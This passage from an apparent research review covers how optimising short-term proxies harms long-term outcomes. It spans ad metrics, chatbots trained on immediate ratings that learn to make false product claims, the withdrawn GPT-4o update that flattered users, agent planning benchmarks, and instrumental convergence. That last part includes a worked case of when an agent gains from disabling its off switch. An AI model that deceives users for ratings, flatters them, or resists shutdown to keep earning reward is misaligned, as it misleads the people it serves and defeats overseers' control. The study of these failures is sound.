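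*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of which customers a company should target, shows that the choice of surrogate can matter even when the data cover the same early months. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. A surrogate index that used early data to predict 18-month revenue worked better, and after the first month its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month figures.

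### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results. If it shows more ads, it gets more clicks that day. But people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, and then click less on the good ones too. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this *ads blindness* in *Focusing on the Long-term*. The reverse, *ads sightedness*, develops when people learn that the ads are worth a look.

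An ordinary experiment can't measure such learning, because it mixes two effects: the number of advertisements on the page and the habits of the person looking at it. Suppose Google shows four advertisements per search, and people click on each with a probability of 2%. A thousand searches bring 80 clicks. A second group sees five per search, which brings 100 clicks at first. A few months later, the second group's click rate has dropped to 1.5%, and a thousand searches bring only 75. (These figures are invented too.)

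Hohnhold and colleagues separated the two effects in two ways. The first was to end the experiment and show both groups the same number of advertisements again. In the example, the second group would then make 60 clicks and the first 80. Since the pages are identical, the difference must come from what people have learned. This method gives an answer only after the experiment ends. To follow the learning as it happened, they compared people who had seen the extra advertisements for weeks with people picked at random to see them for that day only. Both see five advertisements, but the one-day group makes 100 clicks and the long-term group makes 75.

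Experiments on mobile phones in 2013 and similar studies led Google to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. Measures of users' experience improved greatly, and Hohnhold and colleagues estimated that users responded strongly enough to raise revenue in the long run.

An early measurement can mislead even if neither effect changes sign. Suppose extra advertisements immediately raise revenue by 2%, but learning eventually lowers it by 5%, with half of that drop in the first month and half of the remainder in each month after. After a week, learning has lowered revenue by only about 0.75%, so revenue is still up by more than 1%. It falls below its original level after about 22 days and eventually settles 3% below it. Most experiments in the industry run for two weeks or less, so many companies would have stopped before day 22.

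In an experiment at the music service Pandora, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Statistical methods that predicted the long-run effect from ordinary records, without an experiment, were often wrong there and sometimes got the sign wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces long-running experiments, but that a few of them can show whether an early measure works as a surrogate. If it does, a company can use it to make some decisions without waiting two years.

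### Why the proxy may help before it harms

Google could measure clicks for years because they are easy to count, but some parts of an objective are so hard to measure that the designer leaves them out of the proxy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an agent keeps optimising a proxy that is incomplete in this way.

In this model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. The agent's proxy counts only some of the features. Each feature has a lowest possible level.

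If the agent's optimisation converges, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest level (Theorem 1). Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the optimisation could not have converged. Having a use for the resources is enough to make the agent do this, even if it doesn't dislike the omitted feature.

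Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first. If no feature can fall below zero, this happens:

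| | Start | Best point | Later | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality, each | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Diversity and well-being, each | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 2 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| True utility | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout. True utility rises from 16 to 20, then falls back to 16 and keeps falling. A designer who checks true utility early will find that the proxy is working well and have good reason to continue. The proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement quality are so low that raising them adds more utility than is lost elsewhere.

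The final harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. In the table, they stop at zero and the system ends only 1.9 below its starting point. If it had started with 10 for diversity and nothing for the other three, it would have ended better off, at 14.1 instead of 10. Theorem 2 says the loss has no such limit if, roughly, the features can't grow or shrink forever while true utility stays above a given level. Complete optimisation of the proxy will then push the person's utility below any given level, however low, if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

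Neither theorem predicts when the decline starts, and real agents may stop long before they have fully optimized the proxy. The model also assumes that all features compete for the same resources. Where improving one feature also improves another, an incomplete proxy does less damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the proxy as the features change. In the example, a designer could add diversity to the proxy once diversity had dropped below 5, provided somebody was measuring it.

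### Rating an assistant before the advice has played out

AI companies often train assistants on people's ratings of the assistants' answers. A person who rates shopping advice at the end of the conversation hasn't received the product yet, so her rating depends on how she expects the purchase to turn out. The assistant can influence that expectation by what it tells her.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of training on such ratings. In their main task, a chatbot advises a customer who has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees a list of three products, each with a price and eight features, but some entries are blank. The customer has to ask about the features. She then buys one product or nothing, and rates the service.

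Liang and colleagues scored each customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet her requirement
- if it does, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid

A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 therefore gets 0.8.

Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It picked the better service in pairs of conversations, giving 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version it judged right after the purchase decision, while in the second it first learned whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second version "partial hindsight" because customers who bought nothing got no further information.

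They used the comparisons to train a small open model, Llama-2-7B, with two standard methods. PPO first fits a reward function to the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to maximise it, while DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons directly. Ratings in the table run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the judge rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | straight away | 0.97 | −0.71 |
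| PPO | after learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | straight away | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | after learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose almost to the maximum while true utility fell below zero. A customer scores below zero only if she buys an unsuitable product, so the average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought one and would have been better off without the chatbot. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. PPO, which lets the chatbot search for new answers that the reward function scores highly, produced a significantly wider gap between ratings and utility than DPO.

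The result with hindsight, 0.18, is much better, but it means customers did only slightly better than if they had bought nothing. When the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses, Liang and colleagues again found that immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

They also had 200 people use chatbots based on the newer Llama-3-8B. The participants looked for a product in one of ten scenarios, asked questions from a short menu and got answers the chatbots had written beforehand. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

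| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. A company comparing them by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one, and might have picked the other. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

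The participants weren't spending their own money, and the "later" outcome was a single fact that they learned minutes afterwards. The training ratings came from a language model, which may be easier or harder to mislead than people. The study still clearly shows that the timing of the rating can determine whether training rewards a false claim, since the two chatbots differed in little else.

### How far the hindsight has to reach

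Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting customers suffer bad advice to train the chatbot would be wrong. Liang and colleagues instead have a language model simulate what happens after the purchase, without seeing what the chatbot told the customer. A false claim about 8K resolution can raise the customer's hopes but doesn't change the simulated television, so it no longer gets a better rating. The method worked even with a weak simulator. PPO training still gave a true utility of 0.12 when the small chatbot model itself predicted the outcomes.

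Errors in the simulation can still reward bad advice. Suppose the simulation leaves out the cheap lamps' tendency to fail. An assistant that recommends them will get good ratings without lying. If the simulator consistently overrates a product, training will favour that product, for the same reason that an optimiser finds the ten misleading changes among 1,000.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference in utility between two courses of action is wrong by at most

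γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the user's discount factor and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards in a step. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, the possible error is about 20 after twelve steps and 0.2 after 100. The bound shrinks steadily, but an actual error may not. For a lamp that fails after twelve weeks, eleven weeks of hindsight reveal nothing and the twelfth reveals the whole cost.

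### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed plainly bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI said in two posts that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company went ahead with the release.

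The limited trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because users in a short trial will prefer more pleasing answers whether or not the answers are any good. The testers' unease was harder to quantify, but it was the only one of these signals that didn't depend on how much users enjoyed an answer or on tests that didn't measure flattery. OpenAI has not published an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward, so we have only its own judgement of how much that reward contributed.

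Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the withdrawal was not a rare accident. Companies mostly train their assistants on judgements of single answers or conversations, which are easy to collect and tend to favour soothing or agreeable answers. The effects on a user's habits, relationships or beliefs can be seen only later, and only if someone looks for them. Companies that measure success by how often people come back also have a business incentive to favour such answers. Anderson and colleagues accept that immediate feedback works well for questions such as whether a piece of code runs, because the user can judge success at once.

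### What happens to users over weeks

A few studies have followed users long enough to compare first impressions with later results. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. About three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no higher than that of people who had talked to it about their hobbies. Willingness to take the advice, which a company could easily mistake for a sign of quality, was therefore a poor guide to its benefit. The advice may still have helped in ways that a general measure of well-being doesn't capture, and a single conversation is a small intervention.

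In another 2025 study, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly a thousand people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. But the researchers didn't set how much time people spent, and lonely people may have used it more. Loneliness and free time could therefore confound this result, as free time did for the streaming service. A company that treated daily use as a sign of benefit would be relying on the same kind of correlation, but in the opposite direction.

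Evidence about cause and effect is better over shorter periods. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to flattering or less flattering versions of an assistant and asked about conflicts in their lives. According to Anderson and colleagues' summary, flattery made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the system. Participants also tended to rate the flattering answers more highly. The study mostly measured intentions that people stated soon after the conversation, and nobody yet knows how many they acted on.

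Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode for ChatGPT-like assistants. Companies would train and test it for long-term well-being, using users' later reports of regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Surveying a random sample of users a month later would be enough to show whether immediate ratings predict any of these outcomes, much as a few long experiments can check a platform's surrogates. Using the later reports as a reward is riskier than using them as a check, because it gives the assistant an incentive to influence users over many conversations.

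## Do today's AI agents give up long-run results for short-run ones?

They often do, but seldom because they are impatient. Language models are more patient than people when choosing between money now and more money later. More often, agents go wrong because they judge each step on its own, overlook signs of later harm, or keep pursuing a sub-goal after it has stopped serving its purpose. Newer models do better on some tests of these failures, but not on all.

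### Are the models impatient?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Psychologists summarise the answers with a number k, such that a sum due in D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value today. For people, k was about 0.013, which makes $100 due in 100 days worth about $43 today. For the models, k was three to eight times lower, which makes the same $100 worth roughly $70 to $86.

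This patience wasn't stable. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, a 4-billion-parameter model became more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient.

A second test offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. A preference for earlier rewards would have led it to choose the $20,000, so this is a failure to reason about the deadline. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models got 95% to 100% of these choices right. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

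*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, chose each minute whether to eat or wait, for up to 20 simulated minutes. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2. Waiting is worthwhile even if a reward loses 3% of its value with each minute of delay (a discount factor of 0.97). In 19,200 runs, the model waited to the end 75.9% of the time, and about half of its failures came at the first step.

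In most of those runs, however, the model was playing a character. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high when it played a child as when it played an adult, and much higher for a character who craved sweets than for one indifferent to them. When Manakina and colleagues removed both age and craving from the prompts, nearly every run lasted to the end. The model was mostly acting out the impatience it had been given. Making it question itself before every answer raised the odds of eating by 42%.

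### Finding patience inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the part of Qwen3-4B that determines such choices. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts with different time horizons, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. This method and three others pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the model. A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy using the activations at layer 26.

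They then tried to change the preference by adding a "long-term" pattern to the model's activations while it was answering. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting the pattern lowered those odds. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the text worse. The intervention worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well at layer 26, where the classifier had been most accurate, so the layer where a preference is easiest to detect may not be the best one for changing it.

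The evidence comes from one small model and mainly one financial task. The same layers also hold unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. If the method carries over to larger models, it could help with an agent that discounts future results too heavily, but it wouldn't help with a patient agent that doesn't foresee the harm to later results.

### When each step looks right

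In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models fail at long tasks because they choose one step at a time. They describe step-by-step reasoning as a *greedy* policy, which scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. Their proposition is that if the score ranks one action above another in some state, then for any number M, however large, there is an environment in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M.

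The proof needs only two actions and two steps:

| Action | Score | Reward now | Reward on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0 | M |

The greedy agent takes a and earns nothing. Since M can be any number, there is no limit to what the agent can lose.

This result is limited because the proof assumes nothing about how the score relates to later rewards. If the score were the true value of each action, b would score M and the greedy agent would take it. The proposition therefore shows only that a score which ignores consequences can be arbitrarily bad. It doesn't establish whether a language model's reasoning amounts to such a score, since a model can mention later consequences while reasoning about the next step.

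Considering more options doesn't solve the problem. *Beam search*, which keeps the B best partial plans instead of only one, still drops the good action immediately if it scores 0 and B + 1 worthless actions score 1. *Lookahead* solves this example, because an agent that simulates one further step sees the reward of M.

Lookahead has its own limit, though. Suppose an agent simulates k steps and each good choice pays off one step later than that. Its options then look equal, and if the score breaks the tie the wrong way each time, the agent loses at least

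R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

over a task of H steps, where R_max is the largest possible reward for a step and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With H = 101 and k = 3, it misses 25 full rewards.

### How often models walk into a trap

To test real models, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by following links in a network of facts. To name the river in an author's home town, for example, the agent would go from the author to the town and then to the river. They gave the agent a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer. The agent could see where it was and where each link led, so missing information can't explain its failures.

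They built *myopic traps* into the first step. For each question, they listed every available link and calculated its immediate score and the shortest route from there to a correct answer. A link was a trap if it scored among the highest but made the answer unreachable, or much further away than another link would have. In the river example, a link from the author to her book about rivers might score well but leave no route to the answer. Every question had at least one safe first link, so the agent always had a way to succeed.

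| Method | Chose a trap first | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead, two steps | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues' own method, FLARE, simulates several routes up to three steps long, has a language model compare whole routes, and uses the result to rate each route's first step. The agent then takes only one step before it plans again. All the methods the researchers compared did about equally well when they forced the first step to be correct, and all failed when they forced it to be a trap.

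These failures are clear cases of poor planning. But the rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work, because a trap by definition scores highly under the greedy agent's rule. The models were also old by 2026, since Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both date from 2024.

Better planning let a small model roughly match or beat a larger one. On the harder set of questions, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 58.1% right with FLARE in one agent framework, about the same as GPT-4o choosing single steps (58.2%). In another framework, Llama with FLARE got 73.9%, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o choosing single steps. FLARE also raised GPT-4o's scores, to 73.6% in the first framework and 78.8% in the second.

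Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning can't replace explicit planning, but one of their own results makes this less certain. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, an agent that reasoned one step at a time succeeded 61.3% of the time, and FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained to reason with reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without explicit search. Training may teach a model to do some of the planning as it reasons.

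### A supermarket with cheap suppliers

An agent in a real business is rarely told all the consequences of its choices. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models ran a simulated supermarket for 180 days. The simulation uses sales records from a real grocery chain and offers 96 products, each with five suppliers. The store starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. The agent sets prices, orders stock and chooses which 40 products to put on the shelves.

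As in the lamp shop, the supplier's price is visible at once, but its quality shows only later. Poor goods lead to more returns and worse reviews, and worse reviews reduce demand. For each product, one supplier has both the lowest price and the lowest quality. Agents can't see the quality scores, but they can look up each supplier's return rate and customers' ratings.

Across all runs, the agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of the items they ordered and the best one for 21.5%. An agent that picked among the five suppliers at random would choose the best one 20% of the time. Even in the most careful of the selected runs, the agent chose the best supplier for only 34.65% of items.

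For comparison, Zhang and colleagues wrote a fixed set of rules that always buys from the best supplier and sets prices according to past profits. The table shows this reference policy and the best run of each model.

| | Days in business | Final net worth | Goods returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 180 | 131,510 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 8.6% |
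| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 13.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 10.3% |

Only two models lasted the full 180 days, and both ended with less than the 30,000 they started with. The reference policy had an unfair advantage because it could read the hidden quality scores and the true effects of news events. It also managed 38 products a day, while the agents in the selected runs managed one to eight. Its prices were on average within 2% of the level that past sales suggested was most profitable, while the closest agent was 18% off. Because of these differences, the table can't show how much the cheap suppliers cost the agents. Running the same reference policy with the cheapest suppliers would give a better estimate.

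Missing information explains part of the agents' behaviour. Grok-4.3 never gathered all the relevant evidence before it placed an order or changed a price. For orders, this evidence had to include return rates or ratings. GPT-5.5 gathered all the relevant evidence 97% of the time but still lost money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning evidence into decisions, which is a planning fault.

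The experiment showed little sign of impatience but didn't test for it directly. An agent that is about to run out of cash may also have good reason to buy cheaply, as the shop with a debt did. A researcher could separate the causes by showing the agents the quality scores. If they then switched suppliers, they had lacked the information or failed to work it out from the returns. If they kept buying the cheapest goods despite having plenty of cash, impatience would become more plausible.

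### A better agent that makes the whole chain worse

In the supermarket, one agent bore all the consequences of its choices. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) divided the work among four agents using the Beer Distribution Game, a classic exercise in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a manufacturer. Deliveries take time, and each player pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill. Each sees only its own inventory and its neighbours' orders and shipments.

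Jiang and colleagues started with four copies of a weaker model, either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, and replaced one with a stronger model from the same company, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. They ran each arrangement 32 times, with 20 rounds per run. When the stronger model took over as wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, its own costs fell but the total cost of the supply chain rose.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to short-sightedness and self-interest. The agents gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered but not yet received, as people do in the same game. A player who does this orders again when stock is low and later has too much. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation, because each agent's assigned objective was to minimise its own cost.

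When every agent could see the others' inventories and unfilled orders, a better agent no longer raised the total cost, although its objective was still to minimize its own cost. Missing information therefore seems to have caused most of the increase. The chain did best with four strong models that shared this information, so a company that improves one agent at a time may get worse results along the way.

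### Code that works today

Programming is one of the main uses of AI agents, and tests of coding agents usually ask only whether the program works now. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured what happens afterwards:

1. They took a real software project and deleted the contents of the functions that a later task would involve.
2. An agent rewrote the missing code, and they kept only versions that passed the project's existing tests.
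3. The same model then attempted the later task twice, once on top of the agent's code and once on top of the original human code.

The study tested four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the model solved fewer later tasks when it built on agent code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on the professional projects in SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 did slightly better with agent code on two of the sets. Claude did better on one, but that comparison covered only 16 tasks.

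Each model made only one attempt per task, so some of the differences are luck. But when the two attempts had different outcomes, the one using the human code succeeded 64% of the time, compared with about half expected from luck alone. The average drop was smallest for bug fixes, at about 4 points, and largest for reorganising existing code, at about 8.

Standard measures of messy code mostly failed to explain the difference. The best predictors were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the later tasks and their tests come from the projects' real history and were written with the human code in mind.

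*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own earlier code. It has 36 problems, each with several stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files, then has to add other languages and more complex searches. An agent that builds the rules of Python into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its old code, but no record of its earlier reasoning and no hint of what comes next.

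None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. This is a strict measure, since one early mistake can make every later stage fail. But agents also passed the basic tests alone less often, at 64.6% of stages at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Later stages may be harder, so earlier choices may not explain all of this decline.

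The code itself also got worse. Orlanski and colleagues measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already too complex. Erosion rose in 77% of runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 public Python projects, which deteriorated less often and more slowly.

Neither study shows that the agents were impatient. In Patel's experiment, the agent's work ended when its code passed the tests, so the later task fell outside its horizon, just as next year's refunds fall outside a one-year episode. The agents in SlopCodeBench didn't know the later requirements either, but an experienced programmer would expect some and leave room for them. Telling the agents to write good code reduced redundant code in the first version by up to about a third. But the code then deteriorated just as fast, each stage cost 12% more, and the agents passed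 slightly fewer tests. Telling them to care about quality was not enough, so they either couldn't foresee which shortcuts would cause trouble or couldn't act on what they foresaw.

### Keeping to an old sub-goal

The key collector in the simple game kept gathering keys because of its training. Researchers have also tested whether an agent can start pursuing a sub-goal for its own sake during a single task, without further training. They call this *goal drift*.

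*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests agents that are told to minimise emissions for a first phase, as an instrumental goal, and then to maximise profit. A drift score measures how far an agent's later actions depart from the profit goal. Most models failed to switch cleanly, and a longer first phase of 32 steps made the problem worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten steps of the switch.

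The agents had the new goal in their instructions throughout, so they weren't missing information, and discounting doesn't explain why they would keep reducing emissions. An earlier study of the same problem, *Technical Report* (2025), tested three explanations, including that the agent loses track of instructions that are far back in the text and that it copies the pattern of its own recent actions. When the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler, drift was low. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences, drift was higher, and highest in the models most prone to it in the original test. Copying a pattern therefore seems to matter more than distance from the instructions.

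Strongly worded instructions nearly eliminated drift in one of the 2025 study's other settings, but they didn't when the goal switched. This makes goal drift the closest match among these tests to a means that becomes an end. That comparison may overstate the problem, though. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents often departed from the emissions goal even during the first phase, when it was still the right one, which an agent firmly attached to low emissions wouldn't have done.

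### Longer tasks, uneven progress

All this sits oddly with how quickly agents have learned to complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put this at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. (A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

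Agents could hardly have made such progress without getting better at choosing sub-goals. But the measure counts a task as a success once the agent completes it, even if the result causes problems later. An agent could write a program that takes people five hours to write and still produce code that is hard to extend.

The results of Orlanski and colleagues make it possible to compare both kinds of success across successive models.

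| Model | Stages with basic tests passed | Stages with all tests passed | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 9.2% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 9.7% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 8.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 9.7% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 11.2% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 10.7% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 14.8% | 0.49 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both got better at the basic tests. Erosion fell a lot in the code OpenAI's models wrote but rose slightly in the code Anthropic's wrote. The open model Kimi changed in a similar way to Anthropic's between versions K2.5 and K2.6. The share of stages at which it passed all the tests rose from 4.6% to 10.7%, and its erosion rose from 0.72 to 0.76. The small increases in erosion could be chance, since erosion varies a lot from one problem to the next, but OpenAI's decrease is large.

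Newer models can therefore narrow the gap between immediate and later success, but they don't do so automatically as they become more capable. The table doesn't show what OpenAI did differently, and both companies have since released stronger models that these tests don't cover.

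## Why would far-sighted agents pursue the same sub-goals, and does a short horizon prevent it?

Making the shop agent more patient would stop it from buying lamps that fail after twelve weeks. It would also give the agent new reasons to build up cash and to keep anyone from switching it off, since it can't sell lamps while it is off. An agent told to sell as many lamps as possible, or to keep customers happy, would have the same reasons, even if none of these agents wanted money or survival for its own sake.

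Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would, almost regardless of their goals, guard those goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that some sub-goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both theses are right, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and agents with very different goals may still compete for the same resources.

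### How much patience it takes

Resources usually cost something now and pay off later, so an agent has to value the future to some extent before it will gather them. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step forever. Alternatively, it can earn nothing for k steps while it gathers resources, and m points per step from then on. The first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second is worth γ^k × m/(1 − γ), so the agent invests when

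γ^k > 1/m, which is the same as γ > m^(−1/k).

This is the rule for late costs again, applied to a late gain. The table gives the γ above which the agent invests.

| Points per step after investing | Wait of 10 steps | Wait of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.933 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.933 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.871 |

With a γ of 0.9, an agent won't spend ten steps preparing if that only doubles its income, but it will if that multiplies its income by a thousand. For a thousandfold gain, even an agent with an effective horizon of just over two steps will wait ten. A designer who relies on discounting therefore has to know how much the agent stands to gain, and a more capable agent can probably gain more, and sooner.

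*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a choice of this kind in a simple simulation. The agent could take 4 points at every step or give them up for a larger reward later. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.4 or below, it always took the 4 points and ended with 792 points. At 0.6 and above, it waited for the larger rewards and ended with 33,000. At 0.5, it sometimes switched between the two options, because their values were close and it planned only ten steps ahead.

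Even a short-sighted agent can gain from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent that earns 1 point per step will be shut down after the current step. It can work through this step and earn 1 point, or it can spend the step disabling the off switch and earn 1 point on every later step, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) at discount factor γ. Disabling the switch is better for any γ above 0.5. If disabling it takes no time, the agent gains from doing so at any γ above zero.

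The end of an episode limits investment more firmly than discounting does. If an agent doesn't discount and its episode lasts T steps, waiting k steps to multiply its income by m earns m × (T − k), while not investing earns T. With a wait of ten steps, an agent that could double its income invests only if the episode is longer than 20 steps, and one that could multiply it by a thousand invests if the episode lasts at least 11. In an episode of ten steps or fewer, no gain is large enough to make investing worthwhile. But the agent still has a reason to avoid being shut down before the episode ends.

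### Power as a range of options

Money and survival both keep options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this observation in a set of theorems. In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't reverse its choice. Each room has two spots beyond its entrance, and the agent can walk between them. In the right-hand room, it can stay at either spot for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one and must leave the other right after reaching it.

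Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the value of the state if the agent follows the best policy for that reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns the remaining total into a discounted average per step.

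Suppose the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, it can't stay in one of the two spots, and half the time that spot is the better one.

| Power | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
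|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
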